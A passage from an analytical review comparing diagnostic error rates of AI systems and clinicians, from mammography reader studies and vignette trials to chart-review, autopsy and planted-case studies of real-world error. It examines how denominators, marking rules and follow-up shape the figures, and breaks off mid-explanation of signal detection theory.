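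Of the 240 breasts, 70 had cancer, 161 were normal and nine had benign changes. RSNA reports that the readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, compared with 91% and 77% for the AI. With 70 cancers, the difference in sensitivity amounts to one breast. The margin of error around the AI's 91% is about seven percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for either the readers or the AI.

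The researchers had also set the AI's recall threshold to match the readers' average performance before they compared these figures. That is a reasonable way to test whether the tool can tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as people can, but it also partly explains why the sensitivities were nearly identical. A hospital must choose the threshold before it knows which women have cancer, and the choice affects which cancers the tool marks. ITN Online reproduces a mammogram with a cancer that the tool no longer marked once its threshold reached 3.06.

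The readers' specificity of 76% means that they raised a false alarm on 24% of the breasts without cancer. The Dutch radiologists in van der Waal and colleagues' study judged only 2.26% of their ordinary screening readings abnormal, cancers included. The countries differ, and one study counts breasts while the other counts women's mammograms, but no screening programme could send a quarter of healthy women for more tests. Hard cases and an enriched set probably account for most of the gap. The readers' 10% miss rate came from the same hard cases under the same conditions, so it is no better a guide to their daily work, but it is easier to misuse because it looks more believable. These figures don't show whether a reader who does well on the scheme also does well at work.

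### Written cases

The best-known comparison of physicians with a language model began as a test of whether the model helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Twenty-six were fully qualified and 24 were still in training, and each had an hour for up to six vignettes (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The cases had never been published, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

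Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the model scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide because the comparison used only six cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes this part of the analysis as exploratory.

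The physicians' scores don't show that they misdiagnosed 26% of the patients, because the raters marked more than the final diagnosis. They also gave points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps. A physician who recognised the disease at once but wrote little would lose marks, whereas language models usually write at length. Thoroughness on paper has some value in medicine, but a thorough answer can still give the wrong diagnosis.

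The problem is starker in a companion trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians answered questions about five cases. A panel of experts had agreed on the marking scheme. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with only conventional resources and took about two minutes longer per case. The median score for physicians with conventional resources was 34%, while a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, scored 86% on the same cases. The score measures how much of the experts' marking scheme a physician's written answers covered, so a score of 34% does not mean that doctors mismanage two patients out of three.

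*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis. A language model supplied the findings in each case. If a physician ordered a test that the patient's own doctors had never run, the model made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have told her that she was on the wrong track. A second model compared her final answer with the published diagnosis and marked it correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. Physicians at Microsoft checked a sample of the marks and mostly agreed with them.

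The researchers told the 21 physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The group spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case and gave 764 diagnoses in total. The best of them got 41% right, about twice the group's average of 20%.

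In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, the ban on reference materials was lifted for some generalists. They got 36% right, against 83% for the AI, according to WFMD. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) gives the physicians' range as 22% to 36%. If the lower figure belongs to those without references, as the 2025 result suggests, then changing that one instruction would have reduced the physicians' error rate from 78% to 64%, still far above the AI's 17%.

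*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese article on the *Science* paper, gives an example of the cases. The patient had bleeding gums, lost teeth, easy bruising, and months of falls and weak legs. GPT-5 working alone investigated a nerve disorder and never found the cause. Microsoft's tool connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. Most family doctors will never see a case of scurvy, and one who suspected something unusual could send the patient to a specialist.

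*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, September 2026) used a setting closer to everyday medicine. It compared a medical AI system called Doctorina with eight physicians in 150 synthetic primary care consultations in Polish, where both had to gather information from the simulated patient. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, and the physicians' first diagnosis did in 57%. When a match with one of the reference's listed alternatives also counted, the scores rose to 97% and 85%. This change in marking cut the physicians' error rate from 43% to 15% and Doctorina's lead from 25 percentage points to 12.

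Another 2026 simulation of primary care, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, let physicians give three diagnoses, and three adjudicators decided whether any was correct. Unaided physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 65% of 120 consultations, and physicians with AI assistance did so in 75% of 140. Doctors in the two primary care simulations thus had quite different error rates, and explaining the difference would require a close comparison of the scripts.

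### Real emergency records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used real patient records alongside several vignette experiments. They randomly selected 80 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks, and could retrieve data for 79. Two internal medicine physicians and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, read each record as it stood at three moments: at triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; after the emergency physician's assessment; and on admission. Each listed up to five diagnoses.

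At triage, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 52 patients, compared with 43 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with 63 for o1 and 60 and 54 for the physicians. *Science* published the study in April 2026. That version used 76 charts, according to Hoodline (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

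The study used real patient data, but the task was a laboratory one. Neither physician met the patients, and their answers did not affect anyone's care. They were also internists reading emergency charts. The comparison did not include the doctors who treated the patients, so the study gives no error rate for the department.

Those treating doctors did contribute to the comparison by writing the records. At triage, the text contained only the nurse's entry, which recorded the main complaint, a note, vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. After the first assessment, it included the emergency physician's account of the illness, examination findings and reasoning about what to do. At admission, it included the hospital team's assessment and plan, so a reader could score well by recognising that the team was right. This helped the physicians as well as the models, and may be part of why the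 gap narrowed.

Two physicians, Rodman and his co-author Zahir Kanjee, set the reference standard by reading each patient's whole record, including later visits, and then graded all the answers themselves. They did not know which answers came from the models, and when asked to guess they nearly always said they couldn't tell, so favouritism is unlikely. But if the hospital had misdiagnosed a patient and nobody noticed, the record would contain the wrong diagnosis, and the graders would probably have accepted it and marked the correct one as an error.

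### Decisions made in actual care

To learn how often treating doctors err, researchers have to judge what those doctors did. In 2025, Zeltzer and colleagues did this for 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. Before each visit, AI software from K Health questioned the patient by text chat and suggested diagnoses and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decision. Experienced physicians later rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' as optimal in 67%.

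This design removes several of the distortions in the other studies. The patients had ordinary complaints, such as coughs and urinary infections, in roughly the clinic's usual proportions. The physicians had their usual tools and workload, and saw real patients on screen. They weren't sitting a test, and they had good reason to care about the result.

However, the raters worked from the record alone. Suppose a patient with a sore throat tells the doctor on video that she had the same thing last month and the antibiotic made her sick. The doctor looks at her, decides she is well enough to wait, and writes a two-line note. A rater sees a missing prescription and no explanation. The AI can't lose marks this way, because all its information came from typed answers that are in the record. The design therefore counts some of the physicians' good decisions as errors. Raters who value agreement with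 guidelines would add to this effect, for reasons clear from Parsons and Rodman's argument about the 85-year-old. The design could also miss some of the physicians' errors, because when a doctor fails to ask an important question, the record doesn't show what the patient would have answered.

The physicians could also look at the AI's suggestions before deciding, and the researchers couldn't tell how often they did. The study therefore compares the AI with physicians who had it available, and doesn't give an error rate for physicians working alone. "Optimal" describes a rater's opinion of the decision, and the researchers did not follow the patients to see who recovered faster.

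Data on agreement between doctors and machines are easier to collect but even less informative about errors. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an analysis of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw the AI's list of diagnoses before choosing their own. They chose its top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and some diagnosis on the list in 84.2%. The clinician's diagnosis therefore differed from the AI's first choice in 39.1% of visits, which is the AI's error rate if we treat the clinicians as correct and the clinicians' error rate if we treat the AI as correct. The figures don't show which to treat as correct, and a clinician who simply copied a wrong answer from the AI would still count as agreeing with it.

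### From fewer errors on the test to clinicians' error rate at work

When a machine makes fewer errors than clinicians on a study's cases, people who cite the study often treat the clinicians' error rate on those cases as their error rate in general. The table shows the scores of physicians working without AI in the studies that counted correct diagnoses.

| Cases | What counted as correct | Physicians | AI alone |
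|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, no reference sources (2025) | One final diagnosis | 20% | 86% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, reference sources allowed (2026) | One final diagnosis | 36% | 83% |
| Synthetic Polish consultations | First diagnosis matches the reference | 57% | 82% |
| Synthetic Polish consultations | Matches the reference or a listed alternative | 85% | 97% |
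| Emergency records at triage | Any of five diagnoses | 48% and 54% | 66% |
| Emergency records after the physician's assessment | Any of five diagnoses | 51% and 61% | 70% |
| Emergency records at admission | Any of five diagnoses | 68% and 76% | 80% |

The physicians' accuracy ranges from 20% to 85%. Differences in skill between them can't explain much of that range, since the two emergency readers gained about 20 points between triage and admission with no change in skill. The choice of cases, the information available and the marking rule affect accuracy more than competence does. The same factors affect machines' scores. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them but somewhere on its list in 78%.

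To measure clinicians' error rate at work, a study would need to meet three conditions. It would have to take patients as they arrive, including those who turn out to have nothing wrong. It would have to score the doctor responsible for each patient, working with her usual references, colleagues and follow-up. It would also need a reference standard that doesn't depend on what she wrote down. The emergency study came close to meeting the first condition by selecting patients at random, but it left out everyone the department sent home. The urgent care study meets the first two conditions better than any of the others, but its reference standard depends on what the doctor wrote down.

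Laboratory studies may make clinicians look worse or better than they are in routine practice. Hard cases and lack of access to references make them look worse. But a vignette includes findings that a physician in a clinic might never have collected, so she might score 90% on vignettes and do worse with her own patients.

It is also difficult to choose which clinicians to compare with a machine. The 552 mammogram readers were a large share of the people who do that job, but the clinicians in the other studies were less well matched to the work. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients. They concede that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The individual may be the right comparison for a rural practice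 with one doctor. But if AI beats one family doctor on a case of scurvy, that is little evidence about whether a teaching hospital would have missed it.

### From fewer errors on the test to fewer errors at work

The second inference is that the machine would also make fewer errors than clinicians in practice. This requires only that the machine's lead in the studies carry over to practice, so nobody needs to know the clinicians' true error rate. The table offers some support for this, since the AI is ahead in every row even though the physicians' scores vary widely. When the physicians in Microsoft's study could look things up, their accuracy rose by well over half, but they were still 47 points behind the AI.

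All the same, a lead on hard cases can disappear in a clinic where hard cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of a doctor's patients have puzzles like those in the journal and that 98% have ordinary complaints. She solves 36% of the puzzles and the machine solves 83%. She is right about 97% of the ordinary patients. Her overall accuracy is then:

0.02 × 36% + 0.98 × 97% = 95.8%

The machine would match her if it were right about 96.0% of the ordinary patients. Being one percentage point worse on common complaints would cancel out being 47 points better on difficult ones. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a rare cancer usually does more harm than mistaking one virus for another, so the machine's lead on difficult cases might deserve more weight. Microsoft's study can't show whether the machine is worse on common complaints. Nori and colleagues say that none of their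 patients was healthy or had a benign condition, so they could not measure false positives.

Peter Brodeur, the emergency study's first author, told Fortune (2026) that AI is good at diagnosis but tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good. In a study where every patient is seriously ill, a tendency to suspect serious illness is an advantage. Satalkin's simulated consultations are more relevant to ordinary practice, and there the AI's lead was smaller but still large. However, those patients were fictional, and the people who wrote the cases decided how the patients would answer questions.

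To perform as well in practice as in the test, the model must also receive information of the same quality. In the emergency study, o1's accuracy rose from 66% at triage to 80% at admission as doctors added their findings and reasoning to the record. A hospital that replaced the doctor with the model could not count on 80% accuracy, because nobody would have written those notes. It could still use the model as a second opinion, which is the task Brodeur and colleagues tested and which they call a proof of concept. They also note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which may be more urgent than naming the disease.

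Software, unlike people, can keep exactly the same threshold in practice as in the test. But the mammography result of 91% and 77% depended on a threshold matched to readers on an enriched set, and that threshold would recall a great many healthy women in a screening programme. Changing it to reach a workable recall rate would lower the sensitivity by an amount the two published figures don't show. The readers would raise their thresholds too, so either the software or the readers could perform better at the new setting.

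Memorised answers could also inflate a machine's score, since old journal cases may be in its training data. Microsoft's researchers held back the 56 newest cases to check for this, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. The AI did at least as well on those as on the older cases, so its result doesn't seem to depend on memorisation.

The urgent care study supports the second inference better than the first. Its software gathered its own information from real patients with common complaints, so a clinic could expect similar suggestions from it in routine use. The size of the AI's lead is in doubt. Raters preferred the AI by ten percentage points, but physicians' unrecorded reasons would explain the whole difference if they affected one visit in ten. A trial that randomly assigned patients to one arrangement or the other, and then followed them, would not depend on what the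 physicians had written down.

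## How often clinicians err in routine practice, and how this is measured

Nobody can tell whether a laboratory error rate is too high or too low without comparing it with a rate from routine practice. Laboratory researchers know the right answer before the clinician sees the case, but in a clinic someone has to discover the error afterwards, and it may never be found. A few teams have avoided this problem by planting known cases in the normal workflow. Others search for errors among real patients. Their published rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because they search in different places and count different things.

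### When another radiologist looks

Hospitals keep their images, so a second radiologist can see exactly what the first one saw. In peer review, a colleague re-reads a sample of completed imaging exams and records any disagreement. Robinson (1999, cited in Brady) found that two observers had major disagreements on 5% to 9% of emergency X-rays, and estimated that each observer made errors on 3% to 6%.

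Peer review picks up errors in routine work, including false alarms and mistakes that never hurt anyone. However, two radiologists can agree that a scan is normal because both missed the same faint tumour, and a reviewer who has seen the first report may be swayed to agree with it. Unless someone follows the patient up, neither radiologist will learn whether the reading was correct.

Departments also discuss known errors at problem-case conferences. Kim and Mansfield (2014) classified 1,269 errors from eight years of these meetings at a US Army medical centre. In 42% the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality, and in 22% the radiologist stopped looking after finding one abnormality. Collections like this show what kinds of errors radiologists make but not how often they make them, because they don't count the correct reports.

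Having a specialist re-read scans sets a higher standard. Briggs and colleagues (2007) had neuroradiologists re-read neurological CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. Specialists catch things that generalists overlook, but this method counts a generalist as wrong whenever a neuroradiologist would have done better.

Differences in expertise don't explain all disagreement between readings of the same scan. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital, also cited by Brady, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports on 26% of scans, and with their own earlier reports on 32%.

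### Looking back from a known diagnosis

Other methods start with patients whose disease has since become obvious. Screening programmes count interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. This requires follow-up of everyone screened, but it reveals misses that no colleague noticed. The count includes some cancers that were not yet visible at the screening. It leaves out slow-growing tumours that the radiologist missed but that caused no symptoms before the next appointment, and it does not measure false alarms.

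Separating missed cancers from new ones requires reviewing the old images, and the result depends on what the reviewer knows. Harvey and colleagues (1993) studied the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found on a later mammogram. Reviewers who did not know the later findings saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases, compared with 75% for reviewers who did. Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe wrongly that they would have predicted it, could account for much of the difference.

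Even 41% may overstate what the original radiologists should have found, because a reviewer looking at old mammograms may guess that they include missed cancers and lower her threshold for calling a finding suspicious. Blind re-reading removes some of the hindsight bias, but it turns the check on routine practice into a small reader study.

The lung cancer figures vary just as much. Muhm and colleagues (1983) found that 90% of the cancers detected in an X-ray screening programme were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case 53 months earlier. Quekel and colleagues (1999) reported that 19% of lung cancers were missed on chest X-rays, with a median delay of 472 days. A cancer counts as visible in retrospect much more easily than it counts as missed, because the reader already knows where to look.

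Autopsies can reveal diseases that nobody suspected while the patient was alive. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared diagnoses before and after death for 100 patients who died in medical intensive care. In 16%, the autopsy revealed a major condition that might have changed the treatment and prolonged survival if the doctors had known of it. In another 10%, it revealed a major condition that probably would not have changed the treatment. Earlier reports put the rate of this second kind of finding between 3.1% and 26.3%, according to *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*.

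Autopsies can't detect errors in patients who survived, and hospitals now perform few of them. Teaching hospitals are supposed to autopsy at least 25% of patients who die, but *AGREEMENT BETWEEN CLINICAL AND ANATOMOPATHOLOGICAL DIAGNOSES IN PEDIATRIC INTENSIVE CARE* reports that few do and that rates are often close to 10% or lower. If doctors mostly request autopsies when a death puzzles them, the resulting error rate will be higher than the true rate among all patients who died.

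### The 3–5% and the 30%

Radiology has two well-known error rates. Leonard Berlin, whom Brady cites, gives an average of 3% to 5% for radiologists' day-to-day work and 30% for retrospective studies. Brady reports both without reconciling them. The two figures could describe the same performance, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that radiologists do better at work than the retrospective studies suggest, or that the daily figure leaves out most of their mistakes.

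Suppose that 12% of imaging studies contain an abnormality. The 12% is purely illustrative. A radiologist who misses 30% of the abnormalities and never raises a false alarm would have these results in 1,000 studies:

| | Studies | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an abnormality | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Normal | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 964 | 36 |

The 36 misses are 30% of the abnormal studies but only 3.6% of all studies. If between 10% and about 17% of studies were abnormal, this radiologist's overall rate would be between 3% and 5%.

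The denominator may not explain the whole difference. Real radiologists raise false alarms, which would add to the daily rate. Hindsight probably inflates the 30%, and the 3–5% leaves out misses that nobody noticed. The averages also come from different studies of different patients.

A reader study's miss rate is a share of the diseased cases, so it should be compared with the 30%. The British mammogram readers described earlier missed 10% of the cancers in their test sets, so they seem to do better in the laboratory than radiologists do at work, although the comparison is rough because the 30% covers many kinds of imaging. They would seem to do worse if the 10% were compared with the 3–5%, but those figures measure different quantities.

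In emergency medicine, too, error rates with different denominators can be confused. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for AHRQ, estimates that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. It also estimates the percentage of patients with a given disease whose diagnosis is missed, which ranges from 1.5% for heart attack to 56% for spinal abscess.

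### What counts as an error

The measured error rate can depend as much on the definition of an error as on the denominator. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive emergency radiology reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. That is three to five times Berlin's daily rate, but they used a different definition of an error.

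A language model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the text of each report without seeing the images. It flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed 117 errors. One report gave the size of a liver lesion as 1.2 cm in the description and 1.2 mm in the conclusion. Another placed a bone fragment first in the left little finger and then in the right. Spelling and punctuation mistakes also counted as errors. An overlooked fracture would not have counted if the text of the report contained no mistakes.

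The rate depends heavily on which of these mistakes are counted. Omissions, such as leaving a finding out of the conclusion, made up 56 of the 117 errors, or 7% of reports. Only six errors were mix-ups of left and right, which is less than 1% of reports. The count excludes errors that the model failed to flag. The model had found 84% of the errors the researchers planted in an earlier test, so the full number of text errors was probably higher than 117. Shen and colleagues also appear to have used reports from before the final review, in which case a senior colleague may have corrected some of the errors before a treating doctor relied on them.

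For cancer, the main question is how long a diagnosis must be delayed before the delay counts as an error. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025), by the neurologist who led the AHRQ review, reports that studies counting even delays of less than a month find errors in more than half of patients, while studies counting only delays of more than about six months find them in fewer than 10%. Fewer than 1% of the errors cause serious harm under the loose definition, compared with a quarter to a half or more under the strict one.

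Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong diagnosis is always an error. *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* explains that some count any incorrect diagnostic label, while others require a missed opportunity to do better. A doctor who sees a child in the first hours of appendicitis, before the typical signs appear, may give the wrong label without having missed any opportunity. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, call their findings discrepancies rather than errors. The emergency diagnosis differed from the later ward diagnosis in 52 of 515 patients (10.1%) at a Swiss hospital, but they concede that the ward's diagnosis is not always right.

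### Reading patients' records

Outside radiology, reviewers often have no image to re-examine, so they read the patient's record. Many start with patients who fared badly. Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults*, had two trained clinicians review each of 2,428 records of patients who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 US academic hospitals. The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 550 records (23%) and judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. Jeffrey Schnipper, the senior author, stressed in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024) that the 23% is not the overall rate in hospitals.

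*Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, by Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, shows how much the measured error rate depends on which patients are reviewed. The researchers applied the same method to 675 of 9,147 general medical cases at a Boston hospital, counting only diagnostic errors that caused harm. They found such errors in 28.5% of patients who moved to intensive care, 12.8% of those who died within 90 days, 7.7% of those with other complications or warning signs, and 5.7% of those with none. The rate was 7.2% when weighted to represent all 9,147 cases.

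These rates imply about 660 harmful errors among the 9,147 cases. About 85 of these errors involved patients who died or went to intensive care. A hospital that reviewed only those patients' charts would find a high error rate but miss more than 85% of the harmful errors. The estimate is rough because the rate for patients without warning signs is based on six errors in 106 cases.

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two internists reviewed the records of 347 medical inpatients from five Swiss hospitals in random order. The study did not select patients by outcome. The internists reported a diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%). That is twice the Boston rate, but it includes harmless errors. Harmful errors affected 43 patients (12.4%).

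Working separately, the two internists agreed on an error in only 18 patients (5%). They disagreed about 48 others and, after discussion with senior colleagues, classed 32 of those as errors too. The paper doesn't explain where the remaining two errors came from. Counting only the errors both reviewers identified independently would have given a third of the final rate.

One case from Marx and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge a decision fairly after the event. A patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics. When the patient's blood pressure fell that night, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue. A reviewer who knows the final diagnosis will find the blisters hard to ignore. Marx and colleagues read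 each record in chronological order to limit this hindsight bias, but doing so cannot remove it entirely.

Error rates per visit are lower in general practice. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of general practitioners reviewed 2,057 randomly chosen consultations at 21 English practices and agreed that 89 (4.3%) involved a possible, likely or certain missed diagnostic opportunity.

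*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) repeats a widely quoted estimate of 12 million errors a year among US outpatients. The researchers who made the estimate searched electronic records for suspicious patterns, such as unusual return visits, and confirmed errors by reading the charts. They combined the results with data on missed bowel and lung cancers and extrapolated to the whole country, which gave a rate of about 5% of adults a year. They thought about half the errors could be harmful, but the 2025 paper describes this as "nearly half causing serious harm".

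The English and American figures are similar but measure different things. If the risks were independent, an adult with four consultations a year, each with a 4.3% risk of a missed opportunity, would have about a 16% chance of at least one that year.

| Source | Patients or visits | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* | English general practice consultations | Missed opportunities | 4.3% |
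| Newman-Toker and colleagues | Emergency visits | Any diagnostic error | 5.7% |
| Dalal and colleagues | Medical inpatients in Boston | Harmful errors only | 7.2% |
| Ackfeld and colleagues | Patients admitted from a Swiss emergency department | Discrepancies with the later ward diagnosis | 10.1% |
| Marx and colleagues | Medical inpatients in Switzerland | Any missed opportunity | 15% |
| Auerbach and colleagues | US inpatients who died or moved to intensive care | Missed or delayed diagnoses | 23% |

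Newman-Toker notes that estimates for hospital wards, emergency departments and primary care all fall between about 4% and 10%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the Boston figure excludes harmless errors. The rates for preventable harm alone are 6.1% for the Boston inpatients and 2.0% for emergency visits.

### Patients who go home

An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, because the patient might recover anyway, see another doctor or die elsewhere. Ackfeld and colleagues excluded everyone who went home, so their error rate covers only patients admitted to hospital. Other researchers look for errors when patients return. Moonen, Mercelina and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic error in the Emergency Department*, looked for missed injuries among people who attended a Belgian hospital's outpatient clinic after minor trauma,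 and found them in 1.39% of cases. Missed injuries in people who did not return, or who went to another hospital, were not counted.

Return visits to the emergency department have the same weakness. *Impact of diagnostic errors on adverse outcomes* describes using repeat CT or MRI scans at these visits to find errors in the original imaging. It cites evidence that at most 6.8% of patients return within a week, so a search of one-week returns would leave out more than 90% of patients.

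The best evidence of how much the method of finding errors matters comes from two studies that Newman-Toker describes, both by one research group at the same two academic hospitals. In the first, the researchers followed emergency patients over time and telephoned them, while in the second they reviewed only records flagged by a warning sign. Harm from diagnostic errors was 18 times as common in the first study as in the second, and deaths from misdiagnosis were 27 times as common.

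Even a complete set of records would not reveal every error. Newman-Toker gives the example of benign positional vertigo, a common inner-ear disorder that causes brief dizziness. A recent prospective trial found that doctors had misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients who had it. Chart reviewers rarely detect these errors because the evidence needed to make the diagnosis isn't in the notes. Most researchers also ignore or badly undercount false alarms, which reader studies measure routinely.

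Careful follow-up is expensive, so studies that include it tend to be small. AHRQ's emergency estimate relies mainly on three studies with a total of 1,758 patients, none in the US. Its figure of 250,000 US deaths a year is based on one death among 503 patients in a single study, a rate of 0.2%. Newman-Toker and colleagues call that rate imprecise but say that indirect evidence supports it. Springston reports in *Several Groups 'Deeply Concerned' About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report* that emergency medicine organisations complained of "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions". They have reason to object to the precision of the national totals, but the much lower rates in large studies of records are not a safe alternative, because those researchers could not see most of what happened after patients left.

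### Comparing practice with the laboratory

Incomplete follow-up can make error rates in the laboratory and in practice appear to differ when they are the same. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 20 of every 100 cancers, but the hospital later learns of only 10 of those misses. The hospital will therefore record 80 cancers found and 10 missed, a miss rate of 11%. If the same radiologists perform as they do at work in a reader study with biopsy-proven cases, they will miss 20%. Someone comparing the two rates would wrongly infer a laboratory effect, meaning a change in performance caused by test conditions.

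A low error rate in hospital records is weak evidence that laboratory studies make clinicians look worse than they are, unless someone traced the patients. Some people defend mandatory review on the grounds that the studies do this, and they may be right, but they need better evidence than untraced records. If an AI tool missed 15% of the cancers in the same reader study, the hospital might reject it because its own records show a miss rate of 11%, even though the tool missed fewer cancers than the radiologists did in that study.

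Supporters of handing work to AI could make the opposite mistake with a figure such as Auerbach and colleagues' 23%. That error rate came only from patients who died or deteriorated, so an AI tool tested on a broad mix of patients would look impressive by comparison.

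## The same radiologists tested in the laboratory and in the clinic

Published laboratory and field error rates come from different clinicians, patients and follow-up methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of being tested. A fairer comparison is between the same radiologists' judgements of the same images, made once in ordinary work and once in a study. Few researchers have managed this, and almost all of them used mammograms, because screening programmes keep the images and record every decision.

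### Re-reading old mammograms

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, gave nine experienced radiologists an enriched set of mammograms. Each radiologist had read some of them in the clinic, while the rest were new to all nine. The radiologists rated every case on a screening scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the original clinical decisions about the same women.

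On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 29). They also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01). On this evidence, laboratory studies understate radiologists' accuracy and consistency, as people who call the comparison with AI unfair would expect.

The wider spread in the laboratory is probably real. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, also found it among 83 US radiologists. Their specificity ranged from 72% to 98% in practice and from 30% to 97% on the test, so at least one radiologist taking the test recalled 70% of the women whom an expert panel would not have recalled. Each test included several dozen such women, so chance would typically move a reader's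 score by only five or six points. At work, audits and recall targets probably push radiologists towards similar thresholds. On a test, with no audits, targets or patients to worry about, each radiologist has to decide how cautious to be.

### Cancers planted in the daily work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the opposite for missed cancers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. A study radiologist picked 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of it for at least two years. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at screening. They had missed others, passing the mammograms as normal a year or two before the diagnosis, although the cancer was visible in retrospect.

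The team gave each case a false name and number and inserted it into the screening queue of an urban teaching hospital. Over nine months, the hospital's 14 breast radiologists read the planted cases among their real ones. They had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Only one radiologist read each case, and the system revealed that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The planted cases raised the share of women with cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%.

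Nine months after the last case was planted, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, this time knowing they were in a study.

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Readers in the clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. One of the seven, a 10 mm patch of calcium specks in a 56-year-old woman, was among the harder cases.

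Evans and colleagues attribute most of this to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect appears in laboratory search tasks even when people can look for as long as they like. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real.

They also concede that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if one woman in ten in a screening queue had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

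### How far a moved threshold explains the misses

Radiologists could miss more cancers in the clinic because they demand stronger evidence there or because they are worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two explanations. It assumes that every mammogram raises some level of suspicion in the reader, and that these levels form one bell curve for women without cancer and another, centred higher, for women with it.

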